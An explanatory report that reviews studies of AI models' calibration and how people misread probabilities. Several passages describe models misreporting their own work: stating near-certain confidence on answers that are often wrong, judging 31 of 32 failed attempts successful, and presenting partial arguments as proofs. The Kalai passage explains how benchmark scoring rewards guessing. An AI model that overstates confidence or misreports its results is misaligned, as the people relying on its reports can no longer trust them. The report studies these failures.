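When the folder held only the relevant documents, the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 90% for all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. After Sánchez added irrelevant documents, 118 answers had a stated confidence of at least 90%. Confidence in those answers averaged 98.4%, and 81.4% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. With only the relevant documents, its answers at 90% confidence or more averaged 94.5%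 confidence, and 94.8% were right. With the irrelevant documents added, they averaged 93.5% confidence, and 88.9% were right.

The real gaps are probably somewhat smaller than these figures, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers, such as "$8.4M" when the answer key had "$8.4 million". Across all six companies' models, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80%, and a provisional re-marking cut that to about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol has another problem that better grading wouldn't solve. It states about 98% confidence in nearly every answer, so users can't tell which ones to check.

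Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to estimate their chance of success on each task before attempting it, then compared the estimates with how often each model succeeded in 32 attempts. The tasks required typing commands into a computer, for instance to repair code or configure a system. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on average. Two much smaller models overestimated theirs by between 22 and 41 points. On one task, the weaker of these, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted 88% and failed every time. GLM-5.2 also predicted 88% on that task and succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%).

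All three models lowered their estimates for the second, harder set of tasks, but by less than their success rates fell, as the older models had done when guessing lifespans. The small models sometimes remained too optimistic even after finishing the work. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful when it reviewed them. Since Suvarna and colleagues tested only one leading model, its 13 to 15 points may not be typical of the others.

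### Forecasts about unsolved problems

Forecasts are a stricter test, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its probability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model gave each conjecture a probability and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers dropped 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, leaving 87.

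The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%. Proof-checking software verified the solutions, though a few rest on geometric facts that the software's library doesn't yet contain.

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

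The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by saying 50% every time. The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures. A randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few conjectures would have done well to start with the highest-rated ones.

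The way the list was made makes the model look worse than it might on problems that someone else chose. A forecaster that makes errors and keeps only the cases with high estimates will keep many that it estimated too high. People select in much the same way when they ask an AI which jobs it can do for them, so the result is a fair warning for that use. Khaitan and colleagues also found a more specific fault, in which the model mistook a plausible partial argument for a full proof. It gave one conjecture a 90% chance, then reduced it to a set of inequalities that it never proved.

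### Confidence that runs the wrong way

The conjecture estimates were far too high but in roughly the right order. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) describes a case where the order was wrong too. Lee gave six models three students' short answers to an exam question about happiness and asked which came from a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old. The youngest student had written the most formal answer. In the basic version of the test, DeepSeek V4 stated 88% confidence on average but was right 23% of the time, while random matching would be right 33% of the time.

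Lee then checked whether each model was more confident when it was right. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right. She found no relationship for GPT-5.6 Sol or DeepSeek V4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.27. If a user had sent these three models' least confident answers to a human reviewer and accepted the rest, the accepted answers would have tended to be wrong more often than the reviewed ones.

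The test used only three texts, one of which contained a misleading cue, so it can't show how often models make confident mistakes, but it does suggest how these mistakes can happen. If a cue such as formal writing produces both the answer and the confidence, a stronger misleading cue will make the model more confident in its mistake. In the same way, a software reviewer might miss a fault in unusually tidy code and be confident that the code is correct.

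Some of the same models appear in several of these studies, and their calibration changes with the task.

| Model | Task | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions about a folder of documents | 99% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Matching writers to ages | 64% | 63% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Questions about a folder of documents | 92% | 89% |
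| Claude Fable 5 | Matching writers to ages | 67% | 94% |

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated when matching writers to ages, but its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 was slightly overconfident about the documents and very underconfident about the writers, so no single correction would suit both.

### Why the numbers are off

One possible cause of overconfidence is the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and its developers adjust it towards the answers that people like. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident answers, the model will learn to give them. There is some support for this in work by Xie and colleagues (2026), cited by Lee. They found that models trained to reproduce example answers tended towards calibration, while models trained to maximise a reward became overconfident.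 But human approval can't be the whole cause, because by 2017 researchers had already found overconfidence in neural networks that had not been trained on people's ratings.

Adam Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Developers compare models on tests that usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, so developers who chase high scores end up with models that guess. The paper recommends that tests announce a penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure, by the same arithmetic as the release panel's threshold. The usual scoring explains why models answer when they should decline. It explains inaccurate confidence figures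 less well, because a model could guess and still state that it is 20% sure. But ordinary tests don't score the stated figure, so they give developers no reason to make it accurate.

Some of the error needs no special cause. If a model states about 80% confidence whatever the question, it will be overconfident on questions it gets right 60% of the time and underconfident on those it gets right 95% of the time, even though it has no general tendency to be overconfident. People show the same pattern, which Michael and colleagues attribute to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. They doubt that noise explains everything, since neither people nor models can allow for relevant facts they don't know they are missing.

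A model may also have better information about whether it is right than its stated confidence conveys. The small model that Cacioli studied stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. The spread of its token probabilities ranked them correctly 70% of the time, and a simple classifier trained on its internal activity did so 80% of the time.

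Cacioli tried to train the model to state the confidence it apparently had internally. He set the target confidence for each practice question by how many of the model's ten attempts had been right. His first attempt, which he had preregistered, made matters slightly worse. It used only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly every example taught the model to state high confidence. When he added the remaining questions, the 55% rose to 77%, but the model now stated almost nothing except 5% or 95%. Its 95% answers were right 77.1% of the time and its 5% answers 22.3% of the time. Its accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 points. This was an unplanned second attempt on one small model, so it shows at most that training can make the numbers more informative, though they were still badly calibrated.

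### Does a stated number express a degree of belief?

Researchers often write as if a model's confidence score measured how strongly it believes something, which philosophers call its credence. Keeling and Street argue that most researchers mean this literally, because many of them want models to be honest about their own state. Calibration doesn't guarantee this honesty, since a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

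We don't yet know whether a model has credences to report honestly. The best evidence that it does comes from classifiers like Cacioli's, which can predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street reply that the model's information about truth needn't work as a belief. A classifier would succeed just as well if it were detecting something like wishes that happened to match the facts. Even if the model has beliefs, they might not come in degrees. Keeling and Street conclude that credences in language models are plausible but unproven, and that even if they exist, the current ways of measuring them may be generally wrong.

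Part of their case also applies to people. They accept that someone who is 95% sure may say 93% one time and 97% another, so varying answers aren't a reason to deny that a model has beliefs. Their objection to token probabilities is harder to answer, because the probability of the word "yes" is different from the probability of a claim.

The release panel can largely ignore whether the AI believes its own numbers as long as the panel has a good record of how past forecasts turned out, just as people can use a barometer to forecast rain even though it has no beliefs. The question matters when the panel has to go beyond that record, such as when it reviews a new kind of software. The panel then has some reason to trust the AI's number if it comes from an estimate that responds to the evidence, but much less if the AI is copying how sure people usually sound about such things.

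### Where the numbers could support a decision now

On short factual questions, the strongest models' probabilities are good enough for decisions where a moderate error is acceptable, such as whether to look up an answer before using it. The same is true of chances that depend on well-documented statistics, where the reasoning models' reports of life expectancy were off by about 4 points on average. An error of that size matters little when the threshold is 25% and most reports are far from it, but it is too large for a threshold of 1%.

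For long tasks and research problems, the ranking of an AI's estimates is more useful than their exact values. The panel could use the estimates to choose which versions to test first, but it shouldn't compare them directly with its 10% threshold. Suppose an AI repairs a fault and reports a 95% chance that the repair works, but is 13 points too optimistic, as GLM-5.2 was on average. The real chance of failure is then 18%, so releasing the version has an expected loss of 1.62, compared with 0.82 for delaying it. A panel that believes the AI will release the version, because the reported 5% chance of failure is below its threshold.

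People shouldn't yet use AI systems' confidence numbers to decide anything that rests on thin or misleading evidence about a person, such as a guess about who wrote a text. The numbers also can't support decisions about rare harms, because checking their accuracy there takes far more cases than these tests contain.

The release panel also wants to know something most of these tests didn't measure, which is the chance that the software will expose customer records. Apart from the lifespan predictions, the tests were about how sure a model was of its own answer or success. Before relying on a reported 15%, the company would have to check the AI's estimates against old versions of the software.

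## How do people misread numerical probabilities?

Even if the company has checked its AI against old versions of the software and found the probabilities accurate, the panel can misunderstand them. People disagree about what a number like 15% refers to, and their reaction to it can change with how it is written.

### A chance of what?

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that at least a trace of rain falls on 3 in 10 days that follow weather like today's. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this meaning. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and the most popular answer was that it would rain tomorrow for 30% of the time. Others thought it would rain in 30% of the region. Under both readings, rain is certain. A few people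 thought 3 in 10 meteorologists expected rain.

The forecast leaves out its reference class, the set of cases that the percentage counts. Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took the antidepressant Prozac. He meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

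A panel member could take "a 5% chance of exposing customer records" to mean that the release will expose 5% of the records. If the panel accepts risks below 10%, it should release the version, but this member votes to delay because they think a leak is certain. The AI could prevent this mistake by saying what the 5% is a percentage of, as in "about 5 of every 100 past versions with similar changes exposed customer records within a year."

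In the rain survey, the misreadings hardly affected the decision. On average, people who understood the forecast would take an umbrella once the chance of rain reached 56%, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to how long it would rain and 51% for those who thought it referred to how much of the area would get rain. This is only mildly reassuring for the panel, since carrying an umbrella unnecessarily is a minor inconvenience.

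Long exposure to numerical probabilities doesn't seem to teach people what they mean. Dutch weather forecasts had included probabilities of rain since 1975, while the Greek mass media didn't report them, yet only a minority in either Amsterdam or Athens chose the meteorologists' meaning. The Dutch weather service may have added to the confusion, because its website explained the percentages partly as the forecaster's certainty and partly as the share of the country that would get rain. A panel could therefore read an AI's percentages for years and still misunderstand them if nobody explains what class of events they refer to.

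### Forgetting how rare the fault is

People also make mistakes when they combine a probability with other facts. In a standard problem, 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Someone who tests positive has about an 8% chance of being ill. Answering 80% ignores the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

The right answer is easier to see in counts. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reproduces this example from a 1995 experiment by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 people with a positive result are ill, or just under 8%.

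The release panel could make the same mistake with the code scanner that raises an alarm for 80% of faulty versions and 20% of sound ones. If only 2% of versions are faulty, then of 1,000 versions, 16 of the 20 faulty ones set off the alarm, as do 196 of the 980 sound ones. A version that sets off the alarm therefore has a 16/212, or 7.5%, risk of being faulty. The panel should release it, since the expected loss is 0.68 from releasing and 0.92 from delaying. A member who knows only that the scanner catches 80% of faulty versions, and that it raised an alarm, may think the risk is 80%.

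The AI can do this calculation for the panel and report 7.5%, but the panel then needs to know which evidence that figure already includes. If a member hears about the alarm separately and raises the estimate because of it, the panel has counted the alarm twice.

Counts that keep the base rate in this way are called natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) tried to reconcile twenty years of experiments on them in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*. In their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, 24% of people solved such problems when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given probabilities, so about three-quarters still gave a wrong answer with the better format. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave such problems to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mostly helped those who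 were already good with numbers.

Counts may help because human minds evolved to learn from counts of things people had seen. A simpler explanation is that part of the arithmetic is already done, so the reader only has to divide 8 by 8 + 95. Either way, the counts help only if they all come from a single group. "80 of every 100 ill people" and "96 of every 1,000 healthy people" are also counts, but they leave out how many people are ill, so the reader still has to factor that in.

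### "20 out of 100" or "20%"

Counts have a drawback when the panel needs only a single risk. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who regularly judge whether patients are dangerous. In one version of the task, reproduced in slides from the National Cancer Institute (2020), the clinicians read that a mental hospital was considering discharging a Mr. James Jones, and that a psychologist whose opinion they respected had assessed his risk of violence. Like the release panel, they had to act on somebody else's estimate.

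*Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) reports that clinicians responded differently to the same risk depending on how it was worded. When told that 20 out of every 100 patients like Mr. Jones would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. When told that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. Both statements describe the same risk for the same class of patients.

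Follow-up studies suggested that people reacted differently because the percentage made them imagine one man who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while the count brought violent patients to mind. One person described "some guy going crazy and killing someone". Slovic and colleagues think people picture the 20 and neglect the 100. They cite an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10, though they knew the odds were worse. In another experiment, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14% of the population, though the second is nearly twice as deadly.

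Most of this evidence is old and uses invented cases, but the clinical result has held up in at least one larger test. When 678 psychiatrists decided whether to admit a patient, more chose admission when the risk was written as a count than as a percentage.

A panel will probably be more cautious if an AI writes "15 of every 100 versions like this one leak" than if it writes "15%". Setting a threshold beforehand gives the panel some protection, because 15 in 100 and 15% are both above a threshold of 10%. The clinicians had no threshold to compare the risk with. Always asking for percentages isn't a good solution, because counts help people reason about base rates.

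### Small risks get too much weight

People can understand a probability and still not weigh it in proportion to its size. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and certain amounts of money, then used the choices to estimate the certain amount each student considered equivalent to each gamble. The median student found a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a certain loss of $14, although the gamble loses only $4 on average. The median student found a 90% chance of losing $200 only as bad as a certain loss of $155, although that gamble loses $180 on average.

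Tversky and Kahneman described the pattern with a formula that turns a probability *p* into a decision weight *w*(*p*), which is how much the outcome counts in the choice:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^δ / (*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ)^(1/δ)

The weight equals the probability when δ is 1 and departs further from it as δ gets smaller. The median estimate of δ was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. At 0.69, a 15% risk of a loss gets a weight of about 22%. In the calculation, 0.15^0.69 is 0.270 and 0.85^0.69 is 0.894. Their sum, 1.164, raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.246, and 0.270/1.246 is about 0.22.

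| Stated risk of a loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 15% | 22% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

The weights people give to probabilities rise steeply near 0% and 100% and more slowly in between. Cutting a risk from 60% to 40% lowers its weight by 13 points, and cutting one from 5% to zero lowers it by 11. People who weigh risks this way may spend nearly as much to eliminate a 5% risk as to cut a 60% risk to 40%.

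For the first panel, the formula changes the threshold. A panel that weighs probabilities this way compares 9*w*(*p*) with *w*(1 − *p*). Both weights have the same denominator, so it drops out, and the panel delays when

9*p*^0.69 > (1 − *p*)^0.69, that is, *p*/(1 − *p*) > (1/9)^(1/0.69) = 0.041, that is, *p* > 4%.

The panel wrote down weights that imply a threshold of 10%, but it behaves as if the threshold were 4%. It therefore delays versions with risks between 4% and 10%, which it should release under its own weights. Each delay at a 5% risk adds 0.50 to the expected loss.

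These figures are only a rough guide to real panels. They come from 25 students choosing between sums of money. The students' answers were noisy, with an average correlation of 0.55 when they valued the same gamble in two sessions. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the 4% weight for a 1% risk and the 4% threshold both go slightly beyond the evidence.

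People who learn about a risk from their own experience tend to make the opposite error, choosing as if rare events were less likely than they are. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) contrasts someone reading a weather forecast or a drug leaflet with someone deciding whether to back up a hard drive, who usually has no summary of the odds. Barron and Erev had found the same tendency to underweight rare events in 2003, in an experiment where people chose repeatedly between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Participants took the gamble 60% of the time, although it loses 3.2 on average.

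Part of this underweighting may be sampling error. An engineer who has released ten versions, each with a 5% risk of a leak, has a 60% chance of never having seen one. If she has seen none, she isn't underweighting her experience. Fox and Hadar made this objection in 2006, and Barron and Ursino (2013) reply in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that underweighting goes beyond sampling error. Whatever the cause, panel members may be too cautious about the first 5% they read and too relaxed about the same 5% after several releases without a leak.

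### Turning a probability into a yes or no

Some people turn a probability into a yes-or-no prediction instead of weighing it. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that when he gives journalists a percentage, they change it to "it will rain" or "it will not rain". The journalists thereby replace the reader's threshold with their own, as the AI did when it reported only "no defect found".

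Medical patients do something similar. *Understanding patients' decisions* (1993), a review of psychological research, describes people who treat safety and danger as categories and so undervalue a partial reduction in risk. Suppose a patch would lower the risk of a version from 15% to 8%. Someone who sorts versions into "safe" and "unsafe" may see no reason to apply it, because the version stays in the same category. But the first panel would delay the version without the patch, with an expected loss of 0.85, and release it with the patch, with an expected loss of 0.72. The patch is worth applying if doing so adds a loss of less than 0.13.

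A person who hears 5% as "it won't happen" will think the AI was wrong if it does happen. The evidence for this is indirect. The 1993 review found that people wrongly judge an action by its outcome, and they seem likely to judge forecasters the same way. If the panel releases twenty versions with a 5% risk each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will leak, even if every report was accurate. If the panel drops its AI after the first leak, it will probably be dropping a good one.

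One leak is still some evidence against the AI. Suppose the panel thought there was a 10% chance that the AI understates risk, so that the versions it rates at 5% really have a 12% risk of a leak. After a leak in one of those versions, that chance rises to (0.10 × 0.12)/(0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 21%. This is a good reason to check the AI's record, but the panel should still think the AI is probably accurate.

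The opposite complaint, that the AI raises false alarms, may be more common. Of every 100 versions that the AI accurately gives a 15% chance of leaking, 85 are sound, so the AI may seem too cautious if the panel delays them all and later learns this. The panel was still right to delay them, because the 15 leaks would have done it more harm than the 85 needless delays.

### When caution isn't a mistake

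Some people who act on a small probability have understood it correctly. The hospital with the 1% threshold would delay a version with a 5% risk because it considers a leak so harmful, and a better explanation of probability should not change that decision.

A panel may decide to delay because it holds such values or because it gives a small risk too much weight. Near the threshold, a panel that rates a leak at 9 and weighs probabilities by the 1992 formula makes the same decisions as one that rates a leak at 24 and weighs them in proportion. To tell them apart, someone could ask each panel for its weights before showing it the AI's estimate, then check whether its decisions match those weights. Another test is to present the same risk in two ways. Mr. Jones's risk was the same for both groups of clinicians, so differences in how bad they thought violence was can't easily explain why one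 group refused discharge twice as often.

Psychologists and economists still disagree about whether probability weighting is an error. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, had people value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and matching payments with no risk, such as 10% of $25 for certain. Their valuations showed the same pattern for both. Since attitudes toward risk can't explain the pattern in the riskless payments, Oprea concludes that much of the weighting comes from mistakes people make when a calculation is complicated.

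In a comment also titled *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues argue that the design confused people. They attribute Oprea's result to the 75% of participants who got comprehension questions wrong, and whose answers were much noisier than in earlier studies. If they are right, Oprea's data don't show that probability weighting is a mistake, and it could still be a preference. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, thinks the data support probability weighting, partly explained by complexity, and show that people's choices under risk are partly irrational.

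The panel can act sensibly before this dispute is settled. If its members still endorse their extra fear of small risks after thinking about it, they can include it in the weights, for instance by raising the 9 to 24. If they don't, they can keep the 9 and follow the 10% threshold even when a 5% risk feels too high.

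## What is lost when probabilities are put into words?

Language models usually express doubt in words. Unless the panel asks for a percentage, an AI that has reviewed the software will probably write that a leak is "possible" or "unlikely". Researchers call such expressions verbal probabilities. Each covers a range of numbers, and readers may differ on what that range is, so some organisations publish lists that define each word.

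### Official word lists

The best-known list of probability terms belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets it out for the scientists who write the panel's reports. American intelligence analysts follow another list, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees their agencies.

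| IPCC term | Meaning | Directive 203 term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

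A 15% risk is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale and "very unlikely" on the American one. An AI that has read both kinds of report could use either scale, so the panel can't tell from the word alone which one applies, if any.

The IPCC's ranges also overlap. "Likely" extends to 100%, so it includes everything "very likely" covers, though many readers would reasonably assume it stops at 90%. The directive gives each term a separate range and forbids analysts to state a likelihood and their confidence in the evidence in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. According to *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently.

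### The cost when everyone understands the word

Suppose the AI reports that a leak is "unlikely", and the panel knows the AI is using the IPCC's scale. The risk could still be 5% or 15%. Since the panel's threshold is 10%, it should release the version if the risk is 5% and delay it if the risk is 15%.

If half the versions with this label have a 5% risk and half have a 15% risk, the average expected loss per version is (0.45 + 1.35)/2 = 0.90 if the panel releases them all and (0.95 + 0.85)/2 = 0.90 if it delays them all. If the panel knew the numbers, it would release the 5% versions and delay the 15% versions, for an average of (0.45 + 0.85)/2 = 0.65. Reporting only the label raises the expected loss by 0.25 per version, even though every report was true and every member understood it.

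The AI could avoid this by always choosing the narrowest term that fits. It would then call the 5% risk "very unlikely" and the 15% risk "unlikely", and the panel could act on the words alone, because its threshold happens to lie on the boundary between them. The panel with the urgent security fix has a threshold of 25%, which lies inside "unlikely", so it still could not tell from that word whether a risk was acceptable. On the American scale, "very unlikely" covers both 5% and 15%, and no term covers the risks below 1% that the hospital would accept.

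The boundaries between verbal categories may not be sharp. A Canadian climate report that borrowed the IPCC's scale says in *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* that its categories have "fuzzy boundaries". A panel whose threshold for release is exactly 10% therefore can't be sure that "very unlikely" means it should release. Whoever draws the boundaries decides which panels can use the words, which is arguably a value judgement.

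Adding more terms would narrow the ranges. GreenFacts, a publisher of science summaries, reproduces a version of the IPCC scale with optional extra terms, such as "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%. But readers may struggle to remember or distinguish more than about seven terms.

### What readers think the words mean

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a test that Budescu and his colleagues ran in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, such as a prediction that heat waves would very likely become more frequent, and estimated the probability that the authors meant to convey. One group could consult the IPCC's table of phrases and their probability ranges. The other saw the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

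In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the authors intended. With the table, only about 19% of the estimates for "very likely" fell within the IPCC's range, compared with about 37% when the numbers were in the sentence. Putting the numbers in the sentence also helped people tell the terms apart and made their interpretations more similar across languages.

Oddly, most people still gave an estimate outside a range printed in front of them. Some may have reported their own opinion of the climate claim instead of what the authors meant, since Budescu and colleagues found that interpretations varied with people's beliefs about climate change. A panel that already thinks its software is safe might likewise read its own opinion into an AI's words.

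In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar test with 924 people, using statements from American intelligence reports and the ranges in Directive 203. They compared four formats and asked each person for the lowest, highest and best estimate of what the report writers meant. They scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the person's range and the official range by the total span of the two. For example, someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the directive says 5–20%, shares 10 points out of 19 and scores 53%.

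| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. Fewer than half the people with a link opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements. Even among people who used the explanations, the overlap was only 44% for the table and 49% for the mouse-over. An AI that links to a glossary would therefore do little to help a panel understand it. The participants had signed up to hear about a research project, so they may have been more attentive than the general public. A busy panel might open the glossary even less often.

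People were least consistent in how they read "unlikely". On average they took it to mean 29% when it appeared in a statement and 22% when it stood alone. In an earlier study by Budescu and colleagues, people reading IPCC sentences put "unlikely" at 44% and "likely" at 54%, though the IPCC uses them to mean below 33% and above 66%. The panel with the 25% threshold would release a version if it took "unlikely" to mean 22% and delay it at 29% or 44%. If the AI had meant 5%, the delay would be a mistake.

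Budescu thinks the IPCC should redefine its probability words to match ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues based the ranges on how Americans used the terms, about 40% of British and Australian estimates fell within them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. But ranges based on the average of many people's readings leave little room for very small probabilities. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for extremes such as 0–1%, though people would have to learn those meanings.

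### Why the same word can mean more or less

The meaning of a probability word also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, describes experiments in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability when the event was common. Readers can use what they already know about an event to interpret a vague word, so "a slight chance of rain" in a wet month probably sounds more likely than "a slight chance of an earthquake".

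In the release example, a member might read "unlikely" as 20% instead of 5% because they remember many leaks. If the AI's estimate already includes those leaks, the member counts them twice.

People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is worse. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, although both conditions were equally common. One explanation is that speakers often soften bad news, so a listener who hears that deafness is "possible" may assume the doctor is being tactful and adjust the estimate upwards.

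That adjustment can be sensible with a tactful doctor, but it is a mistake if the AI hasn't softened anything. It also counts the harm twice, since the panel has already given a leak a weight of 9. If the AI means 5% and the panel reads 15% because leaks are serious, the panel delays a version it should release. Training may not solve this, because even weather forecasters who have learned to match phrases to set numbers translate them differently when the context changes.

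Some phrases also draw attention to the chance that something will happen, and others to the chance that it won't. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would work as when told its success was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. So a panel could translate a word into the right number and still be swayed by whether the AI wrote that a leak was "possible" or "not certain".

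### How language models read and use the words

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) compared how 94 people and ten language models interpreted 14 expressions of uncertainty. Given a statement such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", they estimated how likely Sonia thought rain was, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers scored each answer by the chance that it matched the answer of a randomly chosen person.

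The average person scored 17.6%. Always choosing the most popular answer would have scored 27.6%, the highest possible score. Google's Gemini scored 25.4%, and seven of the ten models beat the average person. So the models had learned the typical human reading quite well, although individual people often disagree with it.

The models did worse when they knew whether the statement was true. The six best models gave the same word an average of 7 points less when it described a false statement, such as a wrong answer to a trivia question, than when it described a true one. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. The human answers shifted much less. In an illustration from the paper, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two studies whose authors thought a conclusion "probable". In the climate change headline, the scientists "conclude" that humans were the main cause. The headline about a supposed link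 between vaccination and autism mentioned only a "possible link".

An AI that passes on someone else's finding should keep the original level of certainty, although a sceptical headline about vaccines and autism may be good journalism. In the release example, one AI might review the code and another might summarise the review for the panel. If the reviewer writes that a leak is "possible" and the second AI doubts it, the panel may get a weaker warning than the reviewer gave. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may be better at separating the source's opinion from their own.

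Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested how 19 models, including some from 2026, interpreted eleven probability words without any surrounding statement. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the other words higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models' answers seemed to exceed people's by more for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but the researchers consider the evidence for this difference weak.

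If a model also chooses words by these meanings, people will tend to underestimate the risk it estimated. A model might call a 15% risk "unlikely", and a reader might take that as 8% and release the version. But the intelligence and climate studies suggest that some readers would take "unlikely" to mean far more than 15%. A company can't know which way its own members will err without testing them, so it can't correct for the error with a fixed adjustment.

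Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or phrase, then asked in a separate query what number that wording represented. A model that turned every number into "even chance" and back into 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but four smaller models were off by more than 25, the worst by 27.7.

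When the same model puts a probability into words and then converts the words back into a number, the error is 4.5 points. Even that could turn a 12% risk into 7.5%, which is on the other side of the panel's threshold. A person reading the words adds their own misreading.

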